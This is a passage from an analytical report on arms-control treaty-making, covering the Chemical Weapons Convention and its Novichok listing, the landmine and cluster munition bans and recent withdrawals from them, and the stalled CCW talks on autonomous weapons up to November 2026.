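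| Schedule 2 | Ingredients and toxic chemicals with some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in printing ink and for making mustard gas |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit, but not what the convention bans. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a general purpose criterion, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

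Chemical companies helped work out these rules. Kenyon writes that industry leaders decided early to support the convention for the sake of their public image. Delegates met industry representatives regularly, and in September 1989 Australia brought governments and companies together at a large conference in Canberra. Some countries also ran practice inspections at civilian plants. The final treaty had terms the companies could accept. Most plants report their output only in broad ranges, a plant making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals can receive at most two inspections a year, and a separate annex protects confidential information. A decade later, by contrast, American drug companies lobbied against routine visits under the biological weapons protocol.

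The hardest question about industry was whether to include plants that made none of the listed chemicals but could switch to them. Von Wagner describes the extreme positions as "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow" and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities", and writes that even the distinction between a "plant" and a "plant site" led to "most intractable negotiating problems". States eventually agreed to declare any site making more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or a plant making 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. They put off inspecting these sites until the fourth year after entry into force.

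Some of the delay moved to national legislatures. The United States was slow to pass the laws it needed to collect data from private companies. Two years after the convention took effect, the United States had still declared nothing about its civilian industry, so inspectors could not visit American factories. Companies in other countries began to ask why they should put up with inspections.

### The right to retaliate

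About 40 states had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on condition that they could answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the negotiations. France wanted the right to keep a "security stock" of chemical weapons for as long as any country that had them stayed outside the convention, and the United States took a similar view.

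In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev agreed to cut their countries' stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002, from about 29,000 tonnes in the United States and about 40,000 in the Soviet Union. They would cut further, to 500 tonnes each, within eight years of the convention's entry into force. A special conference would decide at the end of that period whether to destroy the rest. Other governments would therefore have had to give up chemical weapons without knowing whether the two largest owners ever would.

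The United States changed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, in which its troops faced an Iraqi army known to have chemical weapons. In May, President Bush gave up both the reserve stock and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. On 20 June, the Conference on Disarmament widened the committee's mandate to cover the use of chemical weapons, which the February mandate had left out. Under the new mandate, the committee also had to try to reach a final agreement by 1992.

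### The last fifteen months

From then on the talks moved fast. Australia submitted a complete draft without brackets in March 1992. Von Wagner presented his own text on 18 May and revised it in June and August, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). Any delegation could hold up a passage in a bracketed text by doing nothing, but a delegation that disliked a passage in von Wagner's clean text had to propose something better or take the blame for stopping the treaty.

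Von Wagner left some hard questions for later. In February 1992 Russia had announced that it could not be sure of destroying its stock within ten years. He kept the ten-year deadline but let states start slowly and apply for an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Developing countries wanted the convention to end the export controls of the Australia Group, an association of mostly Western suppliers. They settled for a general article on trade and a promise that the group would review its controls. Accepting that promise probably helped diplomats finish the convention, since disputes over sanctions and export licences still hold up the biological weapons talks.

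The Conference on Disarmament sent the treaty to the United Nations on 3 September 1992. It had interrupted its final meeting so that Asian states could try to divide up their seats on the Executive Council, but they failed. In January 1993, 130 states signed the treaty in Paris.

The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Any 65 states could bring it into force, so no state had the kind of veto that has kept the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty out of force. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States and Russia had joined. The United States ratified four days before that date, after a long fight in the Senate, and Russia ratified in November.

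| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal to start of talks | 1968 to 1984 | About 16 years |
| Start of talks to agreed text | 1984 to September 1992 | About 8½ years |
| Agreed text to entry into force | September 1992 to April 1997 | 4 years 8 months |
| New technology to changed rule | No change needed for the ban, which covers every toxic chemical | – |

### Two ways to change the convention

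The negotiators did not want amendments to leave some parties following old rules and others new ones, as the Vienna Convention allows. But many of the rules affected rights protected by national constitutions, so parliaments would want to approve changes. According to von Wagner's note, the convention would be impossible to amend if every party had to ratify every change.

They therefore wrote two procedures into *Article XV*. A full amendment goes through these steps:

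1. A party sends the text to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
2. At least a third of the parties must tell the Director-General within 30 days that they support considering it further.
3. The parties hold an amendment conference, no sooner than 60 days after they received the text.
4. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment, and nobody may vote against it.
5. Every state that voted for it must ratify it. Thirty days after the last one does, the amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained.

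The convention has 193 parties, so supporters of an amendment need 65 states to call a conference, 97 votes to pass the amendment, and then at least 97 ratifications. A single vote against the amendment defeats it. Some governments insisted on this veto because they never wanted certain articles to change. The parties have never amended an article this way.

The second procedure is for changes to the annexes on administrative or technical matters, and for all changes to the schedules:

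1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all parties.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to assess what the change would mean for the convention.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change passes.
5. If any party objects, the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, decides.
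6. The change takes effect for everyone 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

If everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody objects, a change takes effect about 360 days after the proposal. Governments don't need to ratify it, though many have to adjust their own laws.

This procedure resembles tacit acceptance, but one state's objection delays the change for everyone, and if the Conference then approves it, the change binds the objector too. The ozone treaty has a similar shortcut for its phase-out schedules.

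Most delegations in 1992 wanted the short procedure to apply to all the annexes, while others wanted parliaments to approve most changes. As a compromise, the negotiators excluded from it the rules on challenge inspections and parts of the annex on confidentiality. The parties first used the procedure in 1999, to ease the rules on shipping saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with uses in medical testing. They used it again in 2005 to add a paragraph on converting old weapons plants to civilian use. The third use was the first to change the schedules of chemicals.

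### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had worked for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. In July Dawn Sturgess died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of poison. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

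Soviet scientists had developed Novichoks from the 1970s onwards, but no schedule listed them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept quiet during the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of weapon. Secrecy therefore accounts for most of the 40-odd years between the invention of Novichoks and their listing, and a faster procedure would not have shortened that delay.

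Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal. Listing them meant states would also have to declare any facility producing more than tiny amounts and open it to inspectors. Global Affairs Canada's 2019 statement, *Canada alarmed by Russia’s objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention*, therefore misleadingly described the proposal as a ban.

The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) give most of the dates. Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* gives the date of the objection.

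| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | – |
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichoks | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Director-General circulates an evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Executive Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Russia objects | 10 April 2019 | 86 |
| Conference adopts the change | 27 November 2019 | 231 |
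| Director-General notifies the parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Change takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The whole process took 826 days, 600 of them after the proposal. The Director-General finished one day before the deadline and the Council on the last possible day, so the fixed time limits worked as intended. No time limit applied to the first 226 days, because nobody had yet made a proposal. In that time the OPCW twice confirmed the identity of the poison, in April and September, and asked governments what they knew about new nerve agents.

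Russia objected four days before the deadline. Without that objection, the change would have passed in mid-April 2019 and taken effect that October. The objection delayed it by about eight months, mostly spent waiting for the annual Conference in November.

Russia had allowed the Council's decision to pass in January, though it reportedly dissociated itself from it. Its ambassador gave Russia's objections that day in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019). He complained that the proposal covered only two families of chemicals, although Russia had sent the OPCW more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds. He argued that one of the two example chemicals was about three times as heavy as the substance found in Salisbury and might not even exist. He also called the proposal politically motivated.

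On 29 November 2018 Russia had submitted a rival proposal with five groups of chemicals. Some overlapped with the Western list, but others did not, including carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The Council declined to recommend the Russian proposal in February 2019 because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then suggested merging the two proposals, but the Western sponsors insisted on keeping them separate. In September Russia dropped the fifth group, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

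Russia's complaint that the Western proposal was too narrow had some merit. The delay led to a wider list, with one more Novichok and two families of carbamates, and Costanzi and Koblentz wanted it wider still because it omitted one known family of Novichoks. But the Conference could have added the extra chemicals later, and Russia's objection delayed the listing of two families that the Council had already agreed on.

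The delay also gave states more time to avoid the new rules, because they did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before June 2020. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed.

### Decisions by vote

Russia could delay the listing but probably could not have stopped it, because the Conference can vote. Under Article VIII, the parties should try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can pass the decision. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia dropped its fifth group once it realised that the others would not support it, so the prospect of a vote helped to produce a consensus.

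On other subjects the parties have had to vote. For two years a joint UN and OPCW team had investigated who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, but in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The OPCW's own investigators could establish only whether an attack had taken place. In June 2018 Britain and its allies took the matter to a special session of the Conference, which voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible. The new investigation team published its first findings in April 2020 and attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force.

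The second vote concerned an ambiguity in the treaty. The convention lets police use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and some governments worried that this would let them use powerful drugs that act on the brain. In 2002 Russian forces had pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 100 of the hostages died. In December 2021 the Conference voted by 85 to 10 to adopt an "understanding" that using aerosols of these chemicals is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

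In both cases a majority extended the OPCW's powers, or settled what the treaty meant, without amending it. Opponents, led by Russia, objected that this amounted to rewriting the convention without the unanimity an amendment requires. Supporters answered that the parties were entitled to interpret their own treaty and that the OPCW already had a duty to ensure compliance. The supporters' argument is stronger on attribution, since an inspectorate that can confirm an attack but not name the attacker is of limited use. But both disputes show why a majority will look for ways around the amendment procedure when a single state can veto any amendment.

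CBW Events reported that the 2018 decision "came at a political cost", because the parties could adopt it only by voting. They had usually agreed the OPCW's budget by consensus, but that November they had to vote on it because it included money for the new investigations. They voted on the budget again in 2019, although they still took most of that day's decisions by consensus (CBW Events, *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership*, 2019). The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document. Even so, the OPCW kept its budget and its investigators, both of which it might have lost under a strict consensus rule.

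### The Scientific Advisory Board

The convention also created a 25-member Scientific Advisory Board to advise the Director-General. Delegates to the biological weapons talks considered the board as a model for their own science body. The Director-General can set up a temporary working group on a particular subject without waiting for a meeting of the parties.

The board cannot add chemicals to the schedules. After the Salisbury attack, the Director-General asked it to collect published information on new nerve agents, and the board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks. This finding helped show that they belonged on Schedule 1, but a government still had to propose the change.

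More recently the board has turned to AI. In 2022 scientists at an American drug company reported that they had altered a program for designing medicines so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be deadlier. The scientists did not make any of them, and a predicted poison may be harmless or impossible to produce.

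In 2025 a temporary working group of the board began studying how AI could help people design and make chemical weapons and help the OPCW detect them. The OPCW has also run a research competition on AI. The parties could never list tens of thousands of chemicals one at a time, even if each proposal took only a year. But they can list whole families, as they did with the Novichoks, and using any of the chemicals as a weapon is illegal whether or not it is listed. Spotting an unlisted chemical in a sample is harder, because inspectors usually identify a substance by comparing it with a database of known ones.

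## The landmine and cluster munition treaties negotiated outside the consensus forums

The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) took 11 and 15 months to negotiate, compared with eight and a half years for the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both cases, the states seeking a ban had given up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one state could block them, and negotiated with whoever was willing. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

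### Two bans in little more than two years

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes near it, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In 1992 six private groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to demand a total ban. CCW members began negotiating on mines in September 1995 and in May 1996 adopted a revised protocol that let armies keep using them. The protocol required mines to be detectable and required those scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves.

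In October 1996 Canada held a strategy conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Austrian diplomats wrote a draft, and governments discussed it at several meetings before the final three weeks of talks in Oslo in September 1997.

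The United States' conditions at Oslo were exemptions for mines in Korea and for those packaged with anti-tank mines, the option of a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw in wartime. Because the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, American diplomats could not block the treaty alone and had to win over other delegations. They failed and withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September. In December, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa.

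The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and entered into force in March 1999. The partial test ban entered into force faster, in 11 weeks, although Canada's Library of Parliament calls the landmine treaty's entry into force the fastest of any multilateral arms treaty.

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter many small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Sweden and several other countries proposed a ban in 1974. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon, CCW members once more failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Norway invited governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of the 49 that attended promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They met again in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

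### Saving time and selecting the willing

Wan and colleagues credit the success of the Oslo process to four differences from the CCW: states committed to a goal before talks began, they had a deadline, they could vote, and campaigners took part. The Ottawa process had the same features. The treaties these two processes produced also have very little verification.

Agreeing on the goal beforehand probably saved the most time, but mainly because it limited the negotiations to willing states. CCW members had argued over whether to ban mines or only regulate them. In Ottawa, governments that opposed a ban could attend only as observers, so the negotiators didn't have to settle that argument. Willing states still had to bargain. In Dublin, several NATO members insisted on a clause that lets parties fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions, and the treaty exempts some advanced weapons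 with fewer than ten bomblets.

Deadlines alone are a less convincing explanation for the speed of the Ottawa and Oslo processes. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hoped to finish their current talks by the end of 2025 and failed. A deadline puts little pressure on a state that wants no agreement and can block one. In the Ottawa and Oslo processes, a state that wanted no agreement could expect the others to go ahead without it, because the rules allowed a vote. That option made the deadlines credible, even though neither conference had to vote on its final text.

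When governments in the cluster munition talks asked to exempt particular weapons, campaigners challenged them to prove that the weapons were accurate and reliable. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance group, had found that about 10% of bomblets failed to explode on impact and that 25% of those designed to destroy themselves did not work as intended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Bennett concludes that campaigners probably sped up several treaties, most of them humanitarian, but have far less influence over nuclear ones.

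The landmine treaty's negotiators also saved time, without excluding any country, by not creating a permanent inspectorate. Parties report on themselves every year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of violating the treaty. The campaign's researchers do most of the monitoring. Governments could accept this because a country that hid a stock of mines would gain only a small advantage. They would be unlikely to accept it for a weapon that could let a cheating country win a war.

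The CCW's own talks on cluster munitions, which included the United States, Russia and China, provide a rough comparison. They began in late 2007 and were still going in November 2011. By then they had produced a draft that would have banned only older models, which the United States defended as a way to reach the countries that owned most of the world's stock. About 50 states, many of them already in the Oslo treaty, rejected it because they thought a weaker rule would make the newer models seem legitimate. Their rejection shows that supporters of a strict ban can also use the consensus rule to block an agreement. The CCW talks had produced no agreement after four years, whereas the willing states had finished the Oslo treaty in 15 months. But the two groups differed in both membership and voting rules, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

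### Two treaties adopted by vote at the United Nations

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty left the consensus forum much later. The treaty requires governments to assess the risk that weapons they sell abroad will be used for atrocities or other serious abuses. The United States had agreed to take part in the talks only if decisions were made by consensus. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a text after the American delegation asked for more time.

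Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the draft Arms Trade Treaty at the second conference on 28 March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it five days later. By then the major exporters had shaped the text. The United States, for example, had opposed covering ammunition, and the treaty applies weaker rules to it than to weapons. The United States voted for the treaty and later signed it, but never ratified it. Russia and China abstained, though China joined in 2020. The vote therefore saved a text that most large exporters could accept, as a 1996 vote had saved the comprehensive test ban.

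The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is closer to the Ottawa model. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, the General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations on a ban. Delegates negotiated the treaty in about four weeks of meetings in 2017. All the nuclear-armed states and every NATO member except the Netherlands stayed away, and the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty.

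No country with nuclear weapons helped negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so the negotiators could put off the hardest question, which was who would verify disarmament. The treaty says that a country giving up its arsenal must let a "competent international authority" verify this, but leaves the parties to choose that authority later. It entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

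| Treaty | First proposal to start of talks | Start of talks to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force | New technology to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | October 1992 to October 1996: 4 years | October 1996 to September 1997: 11 months | September 1997 to March 1999: 17 months | Mass use in the Second World War to 1999: over 50 years |
| Cluster munitions | 1974 to February 2007: about 33 years | February 2007 to May 2008: 15 months | May 2008 to August 2010: 26 months | First use (1943) to 2010: 67 years |
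| Arms trade | 1997 to July 2012: about 15 years, including preparatory meetings from 2010 | July 2012 to April 2013: 9 months | April 2013 to December 2014: 21 months | – |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 1997 to March 2017: about 19 years | March to July 2017: 3 months | July 2017 to January 2021: 3 years 6 months | First nuclear test (1945) to 2021: 75 years, for parties only |

Leaving the consensus forum shortened the negotiations, but none of these treaties was a quick response to a new weapon, because supporters left only after years of failing to get what they wanted by consensus.

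### The states that stayed out

The main objection to these treaties is that they bind the countries least likely to use the weapons. The landmine treaty has 162 parties and the cluster munition treaty 112. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas have joined neither.

Recent wars support the objection. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party to the mine treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. None of them is a party to the cluster munition treaty.

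The slower consensus process reached more of the important states. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are all parties to the CCW's 1996 mine protocol. But the protocol requires much less of them. Russia can lay millions of mines without violating it if the mines meet its technical standards and Russia records their locations and takes precautions to protect civilians.

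The treaties have had a large effect among their members. ICBL-CMC's annual *Landmine Monitor 2025* reports that 94 parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that parties to the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023, a total of 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign against cluster munitions, knows of no confirmed use of these weapons by any party since 2008.

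Some of those governments would have scrapped old weapons anyway, but members did have weapons to give up. Britain, France and Germany had large stocks of cluster munitions. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined the landmine treaty in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

Compliance with the landmine treaty has been weaker. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but neither has finished. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the treaty, of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies.

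### Restraint outside the treaties

Supporters reply that the treaties have made the weapons shameful, so that even countries that have not joined hold back from using them. Human Rights Watch considers the cluster munition treaty and the stigma against those weapons the biggest accomplishment. Global Rift says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines.

Production figures give this some support. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. ICBL-CMC's 2025 list of producers named 12 countries, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. The other eight were listed only because they had not promised to stop. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get foreign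 sales approved.

American policy on landmines is weaker evidence. The United States never joined the treaty, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines for 32 years. ICBL-CMC dates this moratorium to October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused it, though the campaign against mines may have influenced it. The treaty probably helped shape a 2022 policy under which the United States promised not to use or export these mines except to defend South Korea.

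The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. In November 2024 it announced that it would also send anti-personnel mines, despite the moratorium and the 2022 policy. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but it has since agreed to a three-year contract with the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

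The stigma therefore seems to have been real, but strongest while countries had little use for the weapons. It made mines and cluster munitions harder to sell and to defend in public, which can matter a good deal in peacetime. Once the United States thought Ukraine needed them to hold off Russia, it accepted the criticism. There is even less sign that the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has had an effect, since no nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of it.

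Wan and colleagues want governments to try the Oslo method for autonomous weapons. The record of the landmine and cluster munition treaties suggests that such a treaty might somewhat restrain states that don't join it, though least reliably in a major war.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, said no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. Later that month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty too, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced similar plans on 1 April.

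A state can leave the landmine treaty with six months' notice. The three Baltic states had left by 27 December 2025, about nine months after their ministers recommended withdrawal, which is less time than it took to negotiate the treaty. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

ICBL-CMC points out that some of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to leave. The Latvian military advised against withdrawing in January 2024, and its commander said that other weapons were far more efficient. In December 2024, the Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. These statements weaken the claim that mines are essential, but they do not show that the governments acted in bad faith. The Estonian assessment was explicitly about the situation at the time, and a government may reasonably want a weapon available before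 it needs it. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the state leaving is at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, and Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found that it had been using mines. Ukraine argues that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention. ICBL-CMC answers that the landmine treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so it must apply in wartime. ICBL-CMC's legal argument is stronger, because a ban on a weapon of war would mean little if a party could suspend it when attacked.

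The wartime rule may also encourage early exits. Because a party cannot leave during a war, when mines are most tempting, a government that expects an invasion has a reason to leave while still at peace, as all five did.

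## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans succeeded by taking their negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have kept their talks inside it for 13 years and still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition covers a drone that searches an area and picks a tank to attack, but not one that a pilot steers into a tank by video link.

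Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. A year later the CCW's parties agreed to discuss the subject.

### About 110 days of meetings

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus.

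| Years | Meeting days in each year | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 4, 5, 5 | Informal discussion | Decision to set up the expert group |
| 2017–2019 | 5, 10, 7 | Formal discussion | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020–2021 | 5, 20 | Develop a "normative and operational framework" | No agreement on what to do next |
| 2022–2023 | 10, 10 | Consider states' proposals | A short report on how existing law applies |
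| 2024–2026 | 10, 10, 10 | Write "elements of an instrument" | An agreed set of elements |

The talks total about 110 days over thirteen years, or fewer than nine a year. The group lost a session in 2017 because several states had not paid their dues. Russia objected to holding ten days of talks in 2019, and the parties settled for seven.

The expert group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so its members spent much of their time arguing about whether there should be one. A shortage of meetings can't be the main explanation for the delay, because delegates wrote the 2017 nuclear weapons ban in about four weeks of meetings, and the expert group has had almost five times as much meeting time.

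The 2019 guiding principles affirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles created no new obligations, which is probably why every party could accept them. At the 2021 review conference, many states asked for a negotiating mandate, but others, including the United States, Russia and India, opposed it. The parties agreed only to ten more days of talks.

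In November 2023 the parties gave the group a stronger task. According to the UN record of the decision, they asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could write parts of an agreement as long as nobody assumed it would be binding. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for diplomats, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that the parties wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

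The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. The text would ban autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and limit the others, for example by restricting their targets and the time and area in which they may search.

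By early 2026 the chairman was urging delegations not to raise new ideas. Some delegations complained that the latest version of the text had lost agreed wording on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will. In den Bosch, the chairman, told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Turkey's delegate said the elements would be "a solid basis" for further work, according to another UN transcript.

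Support for negotiations had meanwhile grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 backed it as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

### Five days in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, two and a half times the usual number, and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

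The conference began with a dispute over whether observers could speak (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the European Union speaking (Løvold, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of what followed, although Løvold plainly favours a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try for one year. By Thursday evening other delegations had put square brackets around all the proposal's operative parts. They suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

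On Friday supporters of a treaty began making concessions. They first accepted an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then one with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen no longer specified whether the result would be binding, but it still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

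Both phrases were gone by 3.30. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the same conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The meeting ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The 128 parties agreed that the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The parties would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, so a state that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block the protocol in 2028.

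Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward". The mandate is a small gain because it lets the group draft an instrument and not only its elements. But the parties had left the same question open in 2023, and they still could not agree on an answer after 30 days of meetings over three more years.

Stop Killer Robots' announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the support at the conference. Jurist describes the 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Fewer states backed more specific proposals. Fifty had asked for a strict mandate with a timetable, and about a dozen for a one-year deadline. A vote in Geneva would very likely have produced a mandate to negotiate, though perhaps not a quick treaty.

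Russia made the final objections, but it is unclear whether Russia alone prevented a binding mandate. The United States had also opposed one, and because Russia never gave way, American diplomats did not have to decide whether to block it themselves.

### Disputed definitions

For years delegations could not agree on how to define autonomous weapons. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A broad definition covers these guns, which few governments would give up, while a narrow one may cover no existing weapon. In 2018, for example, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as machines that nobody can switch off once started and that keep learning by themselves, which no army would have much use for.

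Delegates also disagreed about what role humans should have. Many wanted a requirement of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its military directive. An officer who approves a type of target in advance might satisfy the American wording without controlling any particular attack. The chairman's text used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

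These disputes took up much of the group's time, but they don't explain why the talks on a mandate failed in November. The parties had agreed on a text defining the weapons two months earlier, as the news agency AFP reported in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. All sides agree that these duties apply to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether the duties are enough.

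The United States has argued that they are, and that states should apply them through their own military rules. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it also argued that automated targeting could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. At the 2026 conference, it favoured non-binding norms, according to Jurist.

Russia also holds that existing law covers these weapons. It cited its 2024 paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. It has also maintained that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

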